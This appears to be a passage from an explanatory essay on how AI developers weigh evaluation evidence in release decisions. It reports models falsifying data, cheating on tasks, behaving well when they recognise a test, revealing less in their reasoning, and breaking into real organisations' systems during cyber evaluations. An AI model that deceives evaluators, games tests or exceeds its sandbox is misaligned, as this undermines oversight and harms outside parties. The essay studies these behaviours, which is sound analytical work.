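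A developer can also delay a model without rejecting it. OpenAI says it paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. Astra was not involved in the incident, so the incident provided no failure rate for Astra. But it exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls on training and testing that would have mattered for any model with similar abilities.

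### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, at a high reasoning setting, 41% of samples across Apollo's environments included written reasoning that Astra might be in a test, and at the highest setting 51% did. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

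In the earlier calculation, suppose the model recognises half of the 500 benchmark prompts as tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other 250 prompts are then informative, and the ratio for a clean score rises from 0.61 to 0.78. If the model recognised every prompt, the ratio would be one.

OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain the results of its simulation of ordinary work. Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. In tasks where neither model's reasoning showed it, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra reveals less in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

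AISI's findings are weaker evidence of a risk to real systems if Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly identified them as simulated. AISI is investigating whether it does. It also notes that in past incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting, so real systems get little protection from a model that attacks only targets it identifies as simulated.

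### Scores that depend on reading transcripts

A number can depend on how somebody interprets particular events. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated.

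In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at 20-hour tasks, solving 40 honestly, cheating on 20 and failing 40. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the time horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If the evaluators leave out the cheated attempts, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the horizon is 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% and the horizon is longer than 20 hours. Where success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a ten-point change in the rate can change the horizon a lot.

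Someone first has to find the cheating by examining what the model did and deciding whether an odd shortcut broke the rules. METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest, so these decisions matter far more than sampling error usually does. A reviewer who saw only "71 hours" would think the evidence was much more precise than it is.

Other scores depend on less obvious choices. Longer answers tend to score better on HealthBench, a benchmark of health advice, so OpenAI adjusts for length. GPT-5.6 Terra, another version of the model, leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.7 to 55.6 before the adjustment, but both score 57.0 after it. OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench figures nearly three weeks after publishing them because it had set up the test incorrectly. The flags in OpenAI's simulation of ordinary work are also interpretations, since it used a model to review the transcripts and classify what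 was serious.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit of behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports more mixed results. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. In longer conversations, it had improved on biological weapons but become worse on surveillance and influence operations. An overall judgement of the model's safety depends on how much weight each result is given.

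On chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treated some weaknesses more like a veto than like factors to be weighed against a model's strengths. It had judged that weaknesses in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, disqualified it from the higher of two danger levels, which concerns help with novel weapons. Opus 5.5 performed much like that model and had not overcome several of the weaknesses, so Anthropic gave it the same rating. Relying on the earlier judgement is efficient, but it carries over any mistake in that judgement. Modest differences between models can also compound. If each of five successive models is 5% more capable than the one before, the fifth is 28% more capable than the model reviewers originally examined.

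Anthropic used similar comparisons for Claude Opus 5. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi accepted them but complained that the tests of autonomy were saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". A test is saturated when every recent model scores near the top, so it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. Using judgement instead is reasonable, but nobody can say how accurate that judgement is. Outside readers have the same problem. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi doubted that OpenAI's tests would catch new kinds of problem and also relied on an overall impression.

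Anthropic also looked for outside evidence on whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days. Anthropic's card describes the external findings as consistent with its own conclusion that the model is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. METR states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR's work is therefore useful support for one part of the review but not for the rest.

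Real incidents affected Anthropic's assessment too. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its own cyber evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that on three occasions a Claude model had reached the internet and got into a real organisation's systems. In its next system card, on 1 September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after such disclosures.

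That seems a sensible use of narrative evidence. An estimate of "very low" assumes that such surprises are rare, and three of them are considerably more likely if that assumption is wrong. The three incidents cannot give a failure rate, however, unless one also knows how many transcripts Anthropic reviewed. The transcripts existed before anyone reviewed them for this purpose.

Unwelcome findings do not always change a decision. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic reported that some misaligned behaviours had increased but judged that none of the increases affected its deployment assessment. METR (2026) separately reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Such a review covers the developer's reasoning as well as the model's scores.

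### From scores to estimates of risk

Experts have to decide what test score should cause concern, because a model's score is not a probability of harm. For biology, OpenAI compares models with human experts on four written tests. Some models refuse dangerous questions they might be able to answer, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct.

| Test | Warning level | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
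|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge gained from hands-on work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded the warning level on three tests if refusals are counted as correct, and on two if they are not. OpenAI counted them as correct and, as a precaution, treated the model as High risk, the level below Critical. This is a cautious way to handle refusals, but it makes Astra's result on the third test depend almost entirely on questions it did not answer.

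The warning levels are rough. Most are set at a score that about one expert in five would beat, and for the last test OpenAI estimated that score from only 12 people. OpenAI also has to assume that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, and that written questions measure this skill. Beating most experts on such questions does not show that a model could guide a beginner through the work. OpenAI acknowledges that studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

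OpenAI used four tests of biological design to judge whether Astra needed a Critical rating in biology. Astra did not pass the warning level on any of them, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need the rating. One warning level is a correlation of 0.600 between predicted and measured results, which OpenAI chose provisionally with expert advice. The biology rating therefore rested mainly on scores, whereas demonstrations by experts were central in cybersecurity.

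Anthropic expresses much of its reasoning about misalignment in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. The report gives four arguments for this, two of which make such misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any one of the arguments supports, which is legitimate only if they are at least partly independent.

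To see how much this matters, suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each argument would reduce even odds to that level by itself. If the four are fully independent, the combined odds are

$$\left(\frac{15}{85}\right)^2\times\left(\frac{30}{70}\right)^2\approx 0.0057$$

or a probability of about 0.6%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the probability is still 15%. One argument draws on experience with earlier models and another on an assessment of the current ones. If both relied on the same methods for detecting misalignment, a blind spot in those methods would weaken both.

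### Who decides, and whether they decide well

OpenAI sets part of its procedure in advance. Its *Preparedness Framework* says that a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI says that an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a launch, testing further or strengthening protections, and that the company's leadership makes the final decision.

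The rule determines what must follow from a rating, but people still decide holistically whether a model warrants the rating and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI as calling its published safety evaluations "one part of our decision-making", a description that doesn't indicate how large a part they play. OpenAI could make the process easier to check by recording a separate judgement on each kind of evidence before anyone discusses the launch, as structured protocols require.

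Anthropic's system card states its conclusions as the company's own. The company's *Risk Report* describes a review process before internal use and includes Claude's review of the assessment. A Claude model may catch errors in the argument, but it is hardly an independent judge of the risks from Claude models.

These evaluations all measure how models behave, not how often decisions to release or withhold a model turn out to be right. Measuring that would be difficult because nobody can observe what a withheld model would have done after release, just as nobody could observe whether Prosper's rejected borrowers would have repaid their loans. Outcomes are also hard to interpret when a developer adds safeguards after a red team finds a serious failure. If no harm follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the failure may never have mattered much.

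Researchers also have few release decisions to study. A developer that is right 80% of the time has about one chance in nine of getting ten out of ten decisions right, so doing so would not show that its reviews are excellent. Forecasts made during a review would provide more data. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI estimated how often the model would misbehave in its employees' coding work, and it now monitors that work. It could publish the estimated and observed rates for every new model, which would show whether the estimates its reviewers rely on are accurate.
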